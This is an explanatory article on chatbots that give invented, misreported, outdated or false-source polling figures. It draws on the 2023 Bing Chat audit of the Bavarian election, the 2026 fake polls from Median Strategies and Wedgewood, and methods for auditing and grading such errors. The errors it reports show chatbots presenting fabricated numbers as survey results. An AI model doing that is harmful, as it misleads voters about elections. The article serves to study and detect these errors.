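# Invented polling numbers and election statistics in chatbot answers

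## What counts as an invented polling figure

An invented polling figure is a percentage that a chatbot presents as the result of a survey of voters, although nobody had published such a result. Chatbots sometimes produce these figures when people ask who is ahead in an election or how a party is doing. The figures usually look like ordinary poll results, with a party's name, a percentage, and perhaps a pollster and a date. Other wrong numbers look the same but have a different origin, such as a real poll that is years old. Chatbots sometimes invent vote shares too, which are the percentages of counted votes that parties or candidates received.

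On 12 September 2023, before the 8 October state election in Bavaria, Germany, researchers asked Bing Chat, the Microsoft search chatbot now called Copilot, for the results of the three most recent polls. The answer put the Freie Wähler (Free Voters), the smaller party in the state's governing coalition, at 4 percent. The real polls had the party at 12 to 17 percent, according to AlgorithmWatch's *ChatGPT and Co*. A party needs 5 percent to win seats in Bavaria, so anyone who believed the answer would have expected the Freie Wähler, who went on to win 37 seats, to drop out of parliament.

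AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, was running an audit with AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms. In an audit, researchers put a planned set of questions to chatbots and grade the answers against a record of the facts. Their final report, *Generative AI and elections* (2023), reprints an 8 September answer to the same question. The answer gave the Freie Wähler 6.7 percent as an "average" of the last three polls and said the party had lost support after a scandal over an antisemitic leaflet from its leader's school days. In fact, its support had risen. Copilot has changed since then, and AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes its safeguards in German as much more reliable, but few later cases have such an exact record of the question, date and numbers.

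### The parts of a poll result

"The Freie Wähler are at 17 percent" is shorthand for saying that the pollster Infratest dimap interviewed 1,171 people in Bavaria between 5 and 9 September 2023 and estimated from their answers that 17 percent of voters would choose the party. German pollsters usually ask which party people would vote for if the election took place next Sunday. A different question, such as which party people could imagine supporting, would produce a different percentage.

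The *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires pollsters to disclose, among other things, the sponsor, the organisation that did the work, the exact wording of the questions, the population, how they found the respondents, the dates, the number of interviews and the weighting (the adjustments that make the sample resemble the population). ESOMAR and WAPOR, two international associations of survey researchers, set a shorter minimum for any published report, consisting of the company, sponsor, population, sample size, mode of interview and dates. Real polls therefore come with details that readers can use to trace them, which a bare figure such as "4 percent" lacks.

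The margin of error is the part that readers most often misjudge. infratest dimap's *Demokratiereport Bayern 2025* (2025), a survey of 1,011 eligible voters for the Bavarian parliament, gives a margin of 2 percentage points for a share of 10 percent and 3 points for a share of 50 percent. Both follow from the standard formula for a random sample. If a share p of n respondents gives some answer, the margin at the usual 95 percent confidence level is

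1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

In a sample of 1,011 people, the margin of error is 1.8 points for a result of 10 percent and 3.1 points for a result of 50 percent. For the 17 percent result among 1,171 people, it is 2.2 points. The chatbot's figure of 4 percent is 13 points lower, about six times that margin, so sampling error does not explain the difference.

Real polls can still disagree by more than the margin-of-error formula suggests, because the formula covers only random sampling error, and pollsters also recruit and weight respondents differently. In the first week of September 2023, the pollster Civey had the Freie Wähler at 12 percent, while GMS had them at 16. For samples not selected at random, AAPOR allows pollsters to report a margin of error only if they describe the statistical model behind it in detail.

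### Numbers that resemble poll results

The range of 12 to 17 percent that AlgorithmWatch called "election forecasts" came from polls. The mistake is easy to make because several kinds of percentages circulate before an election and news reports often confuse them.

A polling average may not match any of the polls it combines. Polls of 15, 16 and 16 percent average 15.7 percent, and someone who couldn't find 15.7 in a list of polls might wrongly conclude that a chatbot had made it up. A forecast probability is the estimated chance of an event. A candidate with 52 percent in the polls might have an 80 percent chance of winning, and both numbers can be right. In prediction markets, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if a candidate wins, and a price of 64 cents is commonly read as a 64 percent chance of winning.

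A vote share comes from counting ballots, so it has no sampling error, but it applies only to a particular place and election. The official results page *FREIE WÄHLER* (2023) gives the party 15.8 percent across Bavaria, 4.6 percent in the central Munich district and 32.5 percent in Landshut. An answer that gave 4.6 percent as the statewide result would be badly wrong, even though the figure is real.

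### How a chatbot produces a number

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text which words tend to follow which. To write an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text (a word, part of a word, a few digits), the software picks one, usually a likely one, and the process repeats on the longer text. Percentages are produced the same way, and nothing in this basic procedure compares them with a list of real ones. After "the latest poll puts the Freie Wähler at", many numbers are plausible, and the software will pick one unless training has made the model likely to decline at that point. The training text also ends at some date, so it contains no later polls.

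With retrieval, the chatbot's software first searches the web or a database and gives the model the results along with the question. *A Dataset to Assess Microsoft Copilot Answers* (Romano, Angius and colleagues, 2024) calls this "Retrieval Augmented Generation". If the results include last week's poll, the model becomes very likely to copy its number, and the age of the training text matters much less. Bing Chat already worked this way in 2023. According to AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, a Microsoft system named Prometheus connected OpenAI's model GPT-4 to Bing's search index and pulled snippets from web pages, though Microsoft published no thorough technical description. The model still writes the final number piece by piece, however, and their audit found that polling numbers often differed from the linked page even when an answer drew on a single source. Such an error can arise during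 the search, on the web page or when the model writes the answer.

### Four kinds of wrong figure

Suppose a small state with three main parties votes in June 2026. Only two pollsters have published results since the last election. All the names and numbers here are made up.

| Source | Dates | Sample | Lake Party | Hill Party | River Party | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (poll) | 2–5 May 2026 | 1,000 | 38% | 31% | 14% | 17% |
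| Birch (poll) | 9–12 May 2026 | 1,200 | 36% | 33% | 16% | 15% |
| Last election (vote share) | June 2022 | – | 41% | 27% | 9% | 23% |

On 15 May someone asks a chatbot how the River Party is doing in the latest poll. The correct answer is 16 percent, from Birch.

If the chatbot answers "21 percent, according to Birch", the number is an *invented figure* because it matches no poll, count or survey published by then. Birch is a real pollster, but it never obtained 21 percent for anyone, so citing it does not make the figure any less invented.

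"Birch has the River Party at 33 percent" is a *misreported figure* because the 33 comes from a real poll but is the Hill Party's result. The label also applies if a chatbot changes a real number or attributes it to the wrong pollster or date.

An *outdated figure* is a correct number from an old poll or an earlier election that the chatbot presents as current, as in "The River Party currently stands at 9 percent". Alder's 14 percent would also be outdated if the chatbot offered it as the latest poll, but "14 percent in Alder's poll of 2–5 May" is true. Outdated figures can be hard to tell from misreported ones. A workable rule is to call a figure misreported if the answer puts a false date or pollster on an old number, and outdated if the answer only lets the reader assume the number is new.

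The last kind involves a poll that is not in the table. A website publishes a poll by "Cedar", a firm that never interviewed anyone, showing the River Party at 24 percent. The chatbot finds the page and repeats the figure accurately, but its mistake is to rely on the page at all. This is a *false-source figure*, a number copied correctly from a fabricated poll.

Synthetic polls, which are survey results produced by asking an AI model to play the respondents, are harder to classify. AAPOR tells researchers not to use the words "poll" and "survey" for data that AI created, and to identify any AI-made cases they include in a study. If a website presents synthetic results as interviews with voters, a chatbot that repeats them gives a false-source figure. If the website labels the results honestly but the chatbot drops the label, the number is an invented polling figure under the definition, because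 no survey of voters produced it. A chatbot also gives an invented polling figure when it reports an 80 percent chance of winning as 80 percent support. The definition fits these last two cases a little awkwardly, since both numbers existed before the chatbot repeated them, and an auditor should note where they came from.

### The word "hallucination"

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics used the term "factual error" and deliberately avoided "hallucination", the word many people would use for most of these errors. They object that it likens software to a human mind. A hallucination is also a temporary false perception, whereas a language model's errors are frequent and have structural causes. The word's meaning has varied too. OpenAI first used it for "making up facts", and later for content that is nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources.

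Their appeal to Rice's theorem is a weaker part of their case. The theorem, a result in computer science, is that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. That limits what anyone can prove about programs in general, but it does not imply that a particular chatbot must get polls wrong.

Their own replacement does not sort polling figures very well either. They divide factual errors into "misleading" ones, which are plausible but inaccurate, and "nonsensical" ones, which are entirely made up and, they add, absurd enough to spot easily. But a made-up polling figure is typically plausible, and 6.7 percent for a mid-sized party would not look odd to someone who has not seen the polls. It is more useful to sort polling errors by where the number came from, because an old poll in the search results and a number the chatbot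 made up need different fixes. "Hallucination" covers both, while "invented", "misreported", "outdated" and "false-source" distinguish errors by origin.

### Ruling out the real polls

Checking that week's polls is enough to show that the 4 percent figure for the Freie Wähler was wrong, but showing that it was invented requires ruling out every real figure it could have been, and there are several candidates.

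The chatbot's figure of 4 percent for the Freie Wähler may belong to another party in the same poll. PolitPro's *Latest Opinion Poll for the Bavarian Election* (2023) lists an INSA poll of 1,000 people, taken from 1 to 5 September, with the Freie Wähler at 15 percent and the liberal FDP at 4. If the chatbot attached the FDP's number to the wrong party, the figure is misreported. The figure could also be outdated, since the Freie Wähler won 4.0 percent in the Bavarian election of 2003 and a GMS poll still had them at 4 in July 2008. It cannot have come from the national polls of 2023, which had the party at 3 percent at most before 12 September and reached 4 only in October, after the chatbot had answered.

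The answer of 8 September can be checked more fully because it contained a full set of averages: 40.0, 18.7, 12.7, 6.7, 5.3, 5.0 and 3.0 percent for the seven parties, and 8.7 for all others. Multiplied by three and rounded to whole numbers, they add up to exactly 300, as the averages of three real polls in whole percentages would. Yet no three Bavarian polls between the 2018 election and the date of the answer fit. The far-right AfD's average of 5.3 percent would require the only two polls of that period that had it as low as 5, both from 2020, and those had the conservative CSU at 48 and 50 percent. For the CSU to average 40, the third poll would have needed it at about 22, far below anything that a pollster measured in those years. Invention looks likely but not certain, since the figures could also have come from older polls, polls of somewhere else, a fabricated page or a garbled reading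 of real pages.

AlgorithmWatch wrote in its press release on the audit, *AI Chatbot produces misinformation about elections*, that Bing Chat "invents polling numbers". That may well be right, but the published evidence shows only that the 4 percent figure was false. A single small whole number will nearly always match some real poll of some party in some year. A full row of percentages, or a figure with a named pollster and dates, is much less likely to match a real poll by accident.

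## How to check a single polling figure from a chatbot

A reader can usually check a single polling figure from a chatbot in a few minutes by tracing it from the answer to the web page it cites, then to the pollster's own release, and finally to a list of polls kept by someone else. The step at which the number can no longer be traced is usually a good clue to the kind of error.

### Following the number back

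The first step is to look in the answer for the pollster's name, the interview dates and the sample size, and to ask for any that are missing. A figure that still has no pollster is unverified, but it may be real, because a chatbot can copy a real number and leave out the rest. Details that appear only on request deserve some suspicion, because the model can generate a pollster's name the same way it generates a percentage. It also helps to ask again in a new conversation. If the chatbot credits the same poll to a different firm, at least one attribution is wrong.

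The next step is to open the page the chatbot cites and compare the number, the party and the date. If the page gives the number for a different party or different poll dates, the chatbot has misreported it. If everything matches but the answer presents a year-old poll as current, the figure is outdated. A number that doesn't appear on the page may be a garbled version of one that does, or the chatbot may have invented it. If the link is dead, this check can't show whether the figure is accurate.

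The next step is to find the pollster's own release. It helps to search for the numbers and the place as well as the pollster's name, because secondhand accounts can get names wrong. For example, Traugott (2026), a former president of AAPOR, refers to Median Strategies as "Meridian Strategies" in *Reading the 2026 Polls*. AAPOR expects researchers to publish the main facts about their methods with the results, and to supply certain further details within 30 days of a request. Before it uses a poll, ABC News requires the full questionnaire and the complete overall results, among other things (Langer, 2025, *ABC News' polling methodology and standards*).

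If an established pollster has no record of the poll, the chatbot either invented the figure or attached the wrong firm's name to a real figure. If a release has the right number but gives almost no details about method, the poll itself may be fake. For such cases, Mark Baldassare, survey director at the Public Policy Institute of California, gave CalMatters (2026) this advice: "Call the pollster."

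Aggregators collect published polls and often average them, so their staff have already done some of this work. In the United States they include Real Clear Politics, the *New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne, a site founded by former staff of the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight. FiftyPlusOne leaves out any firm that refuses to answer its questions about method. A list of polls for the race will quickly show a newer poll, or the same number next to another candidate. A poll that is on no list and has no release is probably invented. If there is a release, the aggregators may not have added the poll yet, or they may have decided not to trust it. A missing entry means less for small local races, which often get little coverage.

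A few countries offer a stronger check. Brazil's election law requires polling firms to register election polls with the electoral courts at least five days before publication, along with the client, the cost, the method and the questionnaire. If a recent Brazilian figure has no entry in the register, it was either invented or came from something other than a lawful poll. Deutsche Welle's *Como pesquisas falsas influenciam eleições* (2026) mentions one possible source, straw polls that pass for surveys but are open to anyone who wants to take part. The courts do not check the results in advance, so an entry proves only that a firm filed the paperwork. The United States has no such register.

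The final check is whether the number is a survey result at all. Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*, that in August 2026 a contract on the prediction market Kalshi cost about 65 cents and would pay out if Mayor Karen Bass won re-election in Los Angeles. An answer that used this price to put Bass at 65 percent in the polls would be false. Words such as "odds" or "chance to win" on the cited page, or the name of a market or a forecasting model, suggest that the number did not come from a survey.

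### The Los Angeles poll that never took place

A reader who traced one poll figure for Karen Bass to its source could have found a real-looking release for a fake poll. In August 2026 Median Strategies, which nobody in polling had heard of, interviewed no one but posted results for at least three contests: the Los Angeles mayoral race, the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin and the governor's race in Nevada. The Los Angeles figures were 50 percent for Bass and 39 for her challenger, city council member Nithya Raman, according to the Washington Examiner's *Karen Bass touted fake poll that showed big lead*. *Mysterious Polling Firm Closes After Releasing Fake Poll Results* (2026), citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that Median claimed to have surveyed 560 voters between 30 July and 5 August, with a margin of error of 4.1 points.

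Suppose someone asks a chatbot on Friday 14 August who is ahead. It replies that Bass leads Raman by 50 percent to 39 in a Median Strategies poll of 560 voters taken from 30 July to 5 August, and it links to an article in the *California Post*, one of the outlets that actually covered the poll. Suppose also that the article gives the same figures for the same candidates. The chatbot has then copied the figures correctly, and they are recent.

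Median's release ran to three pages but covered its methods in one sentence, according to NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a 'Social Experiment'*. Its margin of error is not evidence that the poll took place, because the standard formula gives 4.1 points for 560 people, and anyone can calculate that without doing any interviews. The release also claimed that "85.23%" of people who had voted for Spencer Pratt, a reality television star eliminated in the June primary, now backed Bass. Even if all 560 respondents had been Pratt voters, the margin of error on that share would be almost 3 points, so the two decimal places are meaningless. Some real pollsters publish meaningless decimals too, but Median's release also left out who ran the firm.

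Checking the aggregators would have given more reason to doubt Median, since the *New York Times*, Real Clear Politics and FiftyPlusOne all left its polls out of their databases. The 50 percent figure was not a market price, because Kalshi had Bass at 63 to 65 cents. On that Friday, a sensible reader would have concluded that the chatbot had accurately repeated a poll nobody should rely on yet. By Monday evening, the reader could have been more definite and called it a false-source figure.

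The aggregators did not know that the poll was fake. Will Davis, director of election data analytics at the *New York Times*, told Peoples and colleagues that the release lacked basic information about how Median conducted the poll and who was behind it. Mary Radcliffe, head of research at FiftyPlusOne, wanted to know where Median got the voter file it claimed to have used in Wisconsin, and which vendor supplied part of the sample. Median did not reply to either organisation. That was enough to keep the polls out, but Radcliffe pointed out that the firm could have come up with plausible answers.

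Bass was less cautious, writing on social media that the poll was evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum". Several local television and radio stations were also fooled, CalMatters reported, and a widely followed X account that collects polls shared the Nevada figures, according to The Guardian. A spokesperson for Bass later said the campaign's leaders had read the memo accompanying the results and judged the poll legitimate because multiple news outlets had reported on it. It is easy to make the same mistake with a chatbot's answer, especially one with four or five links. If all the linked articles rely on the same release, there is still only one poll to check.

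Pratt may have spread the figures further than anyone, though he clearly did not believe them. By Monday 17 August, his post mocking the *California Post* article had 38,000 likes, while Median's own account had 21 followers, according to NOTUS. A search engine would probably have shown other people's pages about the poll long before Median's.

Plausibility is a poor guide to whether a polling figure is real. After the affair, AAPOR (2026) urged journalists to be careful "especially when results are novel or unexpected", and the Los Angeles result was surprising, given Bass's low approval rating. In Wisconsin, though, Median had Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley. Someone who checked only surprising figures would have missed this one, because Hong was generally seen as the favourite. Crowley won by half a point, as Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) recounts.

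After Noah Goldberg, a *Los Angeles Times* reporter, kept asking questions, Median admitted on 17 August that the results were fake, withdrew all its polls and posted a notice calling the project a "short-term social experiment". Bass deleted her post. Three days later Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate, told the *Guardian* that he was behind the site. Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls* reports his statement that he created it alone.

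The coverage by Peoples and colleagues, CalMatters, Axios and NOTUS contains no evidence that any chatbot repeated Median's figures, and it is unknown whether one did.

### When the aggregators are fooled too

Radcliffe's worry came true two months later. Wedgewood Polls, another fake firm, did have plausible answers. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* cited about 15 of the firm's polls between June and October 2026. *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media* (Roth Smith, 2026) notes that Decision Desk HQ and Silver Bulletin also included its numbers in their averages. During those four months, a chatbot could have quoted a Wedgewood poll accurately, and a reader who followed every step above would most likely have concluded that the figure was sound.

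When FiftyPlusOne asked Wedgewood who its pollsters were, the firm gave two names. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) recall in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* that they independently confirmed one of the men had worked in polling before. They also reviewed the firm's statement of methods in detail. Wedgewood had also collected money from donors for crowd-funded polls.

Real Clear Politics excluded Wedgewood on much cruder grounds. Its director of polling aggregation told the *Washington Post* that the firm had no track record, staff directory or social media history, and that its website looked like a placeholder (Clement, 2026, *Another fraudulent pollster is out of business*). Anybody can make these checks, and in this case they worked better than a detailed questionnaire. They would also exclude some genuine polls. Clement found that pollsters whose websites named no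 staff, including Wedgewood, accounted for 14 percent of the polls in the *Times*'s tracking of national support for Congress and of Senate races in competitive states. One of them, Quantus Insights, added names and photographs to its site after he raised the issue.

FiftyPlusOne needed raw data to catch Wedgewood. It became suspicious of a Wedgewood poll in Mississippi that had Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith ahead by only four points, released just hours after a prominent forecaster had moved the race from "Safe Republican" to "Likely Republican". Wedgewood sent the individual responses when FiftyPlusOne asked for them. Wedgewood said it had set no quotas, but the respondents matched the state's population suspiciously well for volunteers in an online survey.

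FiftyPlusOne then paid $900 for its own poll, with the same questions and sample provider, Pollfish. White respondents made up 48 percent of its sample, compared with 67 percent of Wedgewood's. The clearest sign of fraud was in the identification numbers. In the genuine file, one set of these numbers rose with the time at which people finished the survey, but in Wedgewood's file that set was unrelated to the time. Wedgewood confessed on 20 October, after FiftyPlusOne asked it to explain.

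Few voters would spend $900 to check one number, but they can search for the pollster's name together with words such as "fake" or "withdrawn", and search again before repeating a month-old figure. The *Times* removed Wedgewood's data from its stories, but a chatbot can still pick up the numbers from uncorrected pages.

Real pollsters can also falsify results. In August 2026 The Public Sentiment Institute admitted that it had counted some respondents who chose Jay Collins in Florida's primary for governor as supporters of James Fishback. FiftyPlusOne found in public spending records that Fishback's campaign had paid the firm $1,575 in June. Fishback finished with 10 percent and Collins in the mid-20s, according to Strength In Numbers (2026), a polling podcast. Calling the pollster to check the doctored result would not have helped much. A chatbot that repeated it would be giving a false-source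 figure, although many of the interviews behind it were real.

### Survey results from simulated people

A check can go wrong even when nobody is trying to hide anything, because the crucial fact may be at the bottom of the release. In March 2026 the policy organisation Heartland Forward published a survey about maternal health in the United States. The news site Axios reported its findings, including that 88 percent of Americans saw maternal mortality as a serious problem. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* observed that the write-up looked like a report on any other poll. But no Americans had answered the questions. Aaru, the company that produced the results, had used computer programs to simulate the respondents.

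Heartland Forward disclosed at the end of its *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026) that Aaru works by "simulating thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data". But the document has "poll" in its title and reports support for paid maternity leave as 79.2 percent, much as a pollster would. Axios later added an editor's note that "Aaru is an AI simulation research firm", as quoted in Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*.

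This survey was about health policy, but a synthetic election poll could pass the same checks, because the client is real, the release exists and the numbers match. A reader can look for the number of human interviews, which AAPOR requires researchers to give for each source of respondents. Words such as "simulated", "agents", "synthetic" or "silicon sampling" (a common name for the method) are a warning. FiftyPlusOne does not collect synthetic polls, so a missing entry there is another hint.

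Calling the 88 percent a poll result was the chatbot's mistake only if it read the page after Axios added its note, since until then the mistake was the site's. Anyone checking the number should therefore read the whole cited article, including any note the editors added later.

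## How to measure how often chatbots invent polling figures

Tracing a figure to its source can show whether it is real, but measuring how often a chatbot invents figures takes an audit with hundreds of planned questions. Few audits have asked that many about polls. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics collected 5,759 answers about German and Swiss elections in 2023 and graded 1,374 of them, but they asked about Bavarian polls only 12 times and got three correct answers.

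### The reference record

Researchers start compiling the record of real polls before they grade any answers, so that nobody decides what counts as correct after seeing what the chatbot wrote. Auditors of voting information already work this way. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, and wrote out full answers from official sources before they coded any responses.

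A record of polls also has to be complete, because a number that matches none of the polls in it could still match one that was left out. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared models' daily answers about the popularity of US presidential candidates in 2024 with five polls from major organisations. That may be enough to see whether a model follows public opinion, but an auditor who wants to call a number invented needs every poll published by the time of the answer, including the bad ones.

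Each entry needs the race, pollster, sponsor, interview dates, sample size, question wording and every candidate's percentage, with a saved copy of the page. It also needs the hour of publication, because without it a grader might wrongly call a chatbot's 9 a.m. answer outdated for omitting a poll published at noon.

A second list holds percentages that a chatbot could mistake for current polls, such as old election results, daily polling averages, market prices and the results of known fake polls. It also includes figures from pages about chatbots. Voting Monitor's *Michigan Senate Race 2026*, a web page that tracks what eight AI models tell voters, showed chatbots split on 1 November, with Abdul El-Sayed at about 51 percent and Mike Rogers at about 45. The page showed these numbers, which did not come from voters, beside betting odds and real polls, and a search engine could easily return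 it to someone asking about the race.

Having two people compile the record separately helps, because the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many polls both missed. If one finds 40 polls, the other finds 36, and 32 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 36 / 32 = 45. Together they found 44, so about one is missing. The estimate will be too low if both relied on the same aggregator, so graders still need to search again for any number that is not in the record.

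### Writing the questions

Some questions should ask for polls directly. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked chatbots what the three most recent polls showed, which works well because the question has one right answer on any given day. They drafted their questions after a workshop with political scientists, computer scientists and local data journalists, and native speakers translated them.

Requests for a prediction make invented polling figures harder to count. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) covers 12 models that answered more than 12,000 fixed questions almost daily from July to November 2024. According to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, the questions included requests for predictions and questions in the style of an exit poll. If a model answers such a question with "about 48 percent", that number is an estimate.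 It counts as an invented polling figure only if the answer presents it as a survey result.

Chatbots may also give voters polling figures they did not ask for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter named Taylor who asked Claude for strategic voting options and how she could help stop Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude told her to vote for Karen Bass rather than Nithya Raman. Such advice depends on who is ahead, so a chatbot may well cite polls to support it. An audit can cover these cases with questions like "Who is ahead?" and "Who should I vote for?", sometimes adding the voter's main concern or the candidate they want to stop.

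The third group of questions is about races that nobody has polled, such as a safe seat in a state legislature. Any polling figure in the answer must be invented, unless the chatbot took it from another race or a fake poll. A chatbot that refused every question about polls would get a perfect score on this group, so the auditor should ask the same questions about races that do have polls. The auditor should also check local reports for leaked private campaign polls.

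The overall rate depends on how much weight each kind of question gets. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an analysis of real conversations with Grok and ChatGPT in which 5 to 18 percent of queries were political. People asked for facts much more often than for judgments such as whom to vote for, but these numbers do not show how many wanted polls. Suppose a chatbot invents figures in 20 percent of answers to direct questions and 4 percent of answers to indirect ones. The overall rate is 12 percent if both kinds count equally, but 5.6 percent if direct questions count as a tenth of the total. Publishing a separate rate for each kind of question is safer.

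### The app or the developer interface

An auditor can type questions into the app or website that voters use, or send them from a program through the developer interface (API). The API is faster and gives more control over settings, but the same model may answer differently in the consumer app, which adds its own hidden instructions, tools and often a memory of earlier conversations.

AI companies have used this difference to dispute unfavourable results. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put claims it was investigating to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models through the API and found 39 major errors in five months. OpenAI objected that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that Gemini consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them on the Gemini website.

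Google's retest does not show that the website was better than the API, because the retest also took place later. Full Fact had asked its questions just before publishing each fact-check, and Google ran its retest only after Full Fact contacted it. Several models began giving correct answers once the fact-check was online. Full Fact used the API because it could not tell which version of a model people were getting in the apps.

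According to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), Anthropic raised a similar objection to a test of seven chatbots done for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. The company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API. The non-profit replied that it had found comparable results on the web.

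Many researchers share the companies' concern. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that people who use chatbots do not use the API. The best evidence on how much this matters is in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chatbot interface, within seconds of each other and five times each. They turned off search where they could and told Gemini not to use it.

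The API was more accurate than the apps by 3.4 percentage points on average, and by 3.9 points on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Adding publicly circulating copies of the apps' hidden instructions did not close the gap. On this evidence, an API audit would, if anything, make the apps look more accurate than they are, though the companies suggest the opposite.

That may not hold for election questions with search turned on. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes one addition to ChatGPT itself, made in October 2026, of voting information from the non-profit Democracy Works. An API test could miss the benefit of additions like this, although this one covers registration, deadlines and polling places rather than polls. Nobody can assume in advance whether the app or the API will produce more invented polling figures.

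An audit meant to describe what voters see should use the app with search at its default setting. A smaller set of questions can go through the API at the same time to measure how its answers differ from the app's. Asking these questions again with search off shows what the model produces from training alone. The rate of invented figures should be calculated separately for those answers, because a model without search should respond to a question about last week's polls by saying it doesn't know the results.

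Testing a chatbot through its app is slow and awkward. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics wrote 3,515 questions but could run only 867 of them, because Bing Chat kept blocking their automated browsers with CAPTCHAs. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours and warn that companies' terms of service may restrict automated use. Using whichever is easier for each chatbot, the app or the API, makes comparisons unreliable. De la Fuente and colleagues used the API for five chatbots but typed their questions into Meta's by hand, and they caution that Meta's results are not directly comparable with the rest.

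### Accounts, languages and repeat runs

Tests run from a new account are easy to reproduce, but most regular users have accounts with a history. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers in the Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT answered each question four times in each user's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Differences between two answers given under the same setting showed how much variation to expect by chance. The project measured political slant and found that memory had a small effect. An audit of polling figures could use the same design, though recruiting people costs more than opening accounts.

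The test should include questions in each language that voters in the race use, and report a separate rate for each. De la Fuente and colleagues found that answers about voting were less accurate in Spanish than in English, and Bode and Groome report the same pattern from another audit. Answers in every language can be checked against the same record of polls.

Auditors should spread repeat runs over several weeks. Metaxa and Engler argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026) that one-off audits are not enough because models, hidden instructions and search results keep changing, often without announcement. Auditors cannot find out later what a chatbot would have answered last month, so they need to save each answer in full, with its links, the time and whatever model name the product displays.

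The LLM Election Observatory is collecting models' answers to questions about the 2026 US midterms, along with the articles the models cite. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) uses five of these questions, including one about which party would win the Senate. None of the five asks for a poll, but the Senate question could easily lead a model to give polling figures. The Algorithms+Elections Project names the Observatory as an example of audits that do not reflect how people use chatbots, and objects that such audits typically rely on the API.

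### Fixing the search results

Even in the app, two runs of the same question may differ because the search returned different pages. *Polistemics* (2026), which tests models on German and Dutch party positions, criticises earlier election evaluations for never separating the model's behaviour from this variation in the search results.

Hagar's software, TRACE, can separate them. It runs AI agents (models that can use tools such as web search) inside an open-source program whose settings the researcher controls. The researcher can substitute a search tool that returns the same pages every time. TRACE also logs everything the model receives, including the model name that the company's server reports. It can run the trials in random order so that an unannounced update is less likely to affect only one condition.

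Hagar prepared ten articles for each of the five questions, and one article in each set contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered every question ten times under each of ten conditions, for a total of 3,000 answers. The conditions differed only in whether there was a short note about the user and what it said. When the note described someone who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election, the models cited the false article 6.3 percentage points more often on average. Claude Opus 5.5 cited it in 54 percent of answers, up from 24 percent, while the three OpenAI models never cited it.

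Hagar counted citations, not polling figures, and a model can cite an article to reject it. But a poll audit could use the same method with nine pages of real polls and one fake poll, and the auditor would know every number given to the model. The resulting rate would apply to models using that search tool. Hagar does not claim that TRACE reproduces commercial products, so TRACE cannot replace a test of the apps.

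### Grading one figure at a time

A single answer can contain right and wrong numbers, so the graders first split it into separate claims. In the made-up state described earlier, Birch's poll had the Lake Party at 36 percent, the Hill Party at 33 and the River Party at 16. Suppose a chatbot reports Birch's results as 36, 33 and 21, and adds that Lake leads Hill by 13 points. Two of the three polling figures are correct and one is invented. The lead is also wrong, since 36 minus 33 is 3, but it belongs in a separate column for calculations, as do sample sizes and margins of error.

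Graders need written rules for small decisions. They might accept rounding to the nearest whole number, count "14 to 16 percent" as one figure, and count a repeated figure only once per answer. They then label each figure correct, invented, misreported, outdated, false-source or unresolved. Unresolved figures have too little detail to trace, so the rate of invention has a lower limit, which counts only the clearly invented figures, and an upper limit, which also counts the unresolved ones.

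These distinctions are hard to recover later from broader labels. De la Fuente and colleagues put answers that contradicted the record and answers with invented deadlines in the same category. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics labelled an answer as evasion only if it contained no factual error, so their totals do not show how often Bing Chat hedged and gave a wrong number anyway. Counting those answers requires a separate column for evasion.

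Two people should grade every figure separately, without knowing which chatbot produced it, and a third can settle disagreements. The audit should report how often the first two agreed before the third stepped in. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had 13 coders but brought in a second one only when the first was unsure, a method that misses cases where the first coder was confident but wrong.

Simple percentage agreement looks impressive when most figures are correct. Suppose two graders judge 200 figures and each calls 20 of them invented, but only 15 are the same ones. They agree on 190 of the 200, or 95 percent. Yet graders who labelled 10 percent of figures as invented at random would agree 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

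kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

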